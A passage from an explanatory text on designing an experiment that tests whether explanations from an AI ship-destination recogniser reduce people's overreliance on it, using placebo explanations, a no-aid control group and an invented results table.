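The placebo should look like the real explanation and take as long to read, but give no information about why the recogniser made its prediction. One version could name a move chosen at random from the ship's path. Because that might mislead people, a second version could use a true but uninformative sentence, such as "the system compared this route with routes to each port".

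The recogniser has to be wrong often enough for the test to measure overreliance. Some of its errors should be easy for people to spot and others hard, since Bansal and colleagues found that this difference may change how people respond to explanations. Some ships should be heading for a port missing from the recogniser's list. Participants should not learn during the test whether each answer was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave such feedback only during training, so that people's opinion of the AI would not change during the test.

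Suppose the recogniser judges 16 of 24 ships correctly. These invented results show the average number that each group judges correctly.

| Group | When the recogniser is right (16 ships) | When it is wrong (8 ships) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Predictions | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Predictions and placebo | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Predictions and real explanation | 14 | 4 | 18 |

In this example, people given the placebo accept one more correct prediction and one more wrong one than people with no aid, so the predictions by themselves bring no overall gain. The researchers would not know this without the group that had no aid. People given the real explanation make as many correct judgments as the placebo group when the recogniser is right, and three more when it is wrong. If the researchers had tested people only on the 16 ships that the recogniser got right, the real explanation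 would have looked no better than the placebo.

The researchers could measure the effect of better inference by repeating the test with a recogniser that gets 20 of the 24 ships right. If people who saw only its predictions also judged 18 ships correctly, the more accurate recogniser would have helped as much as the explanation did.
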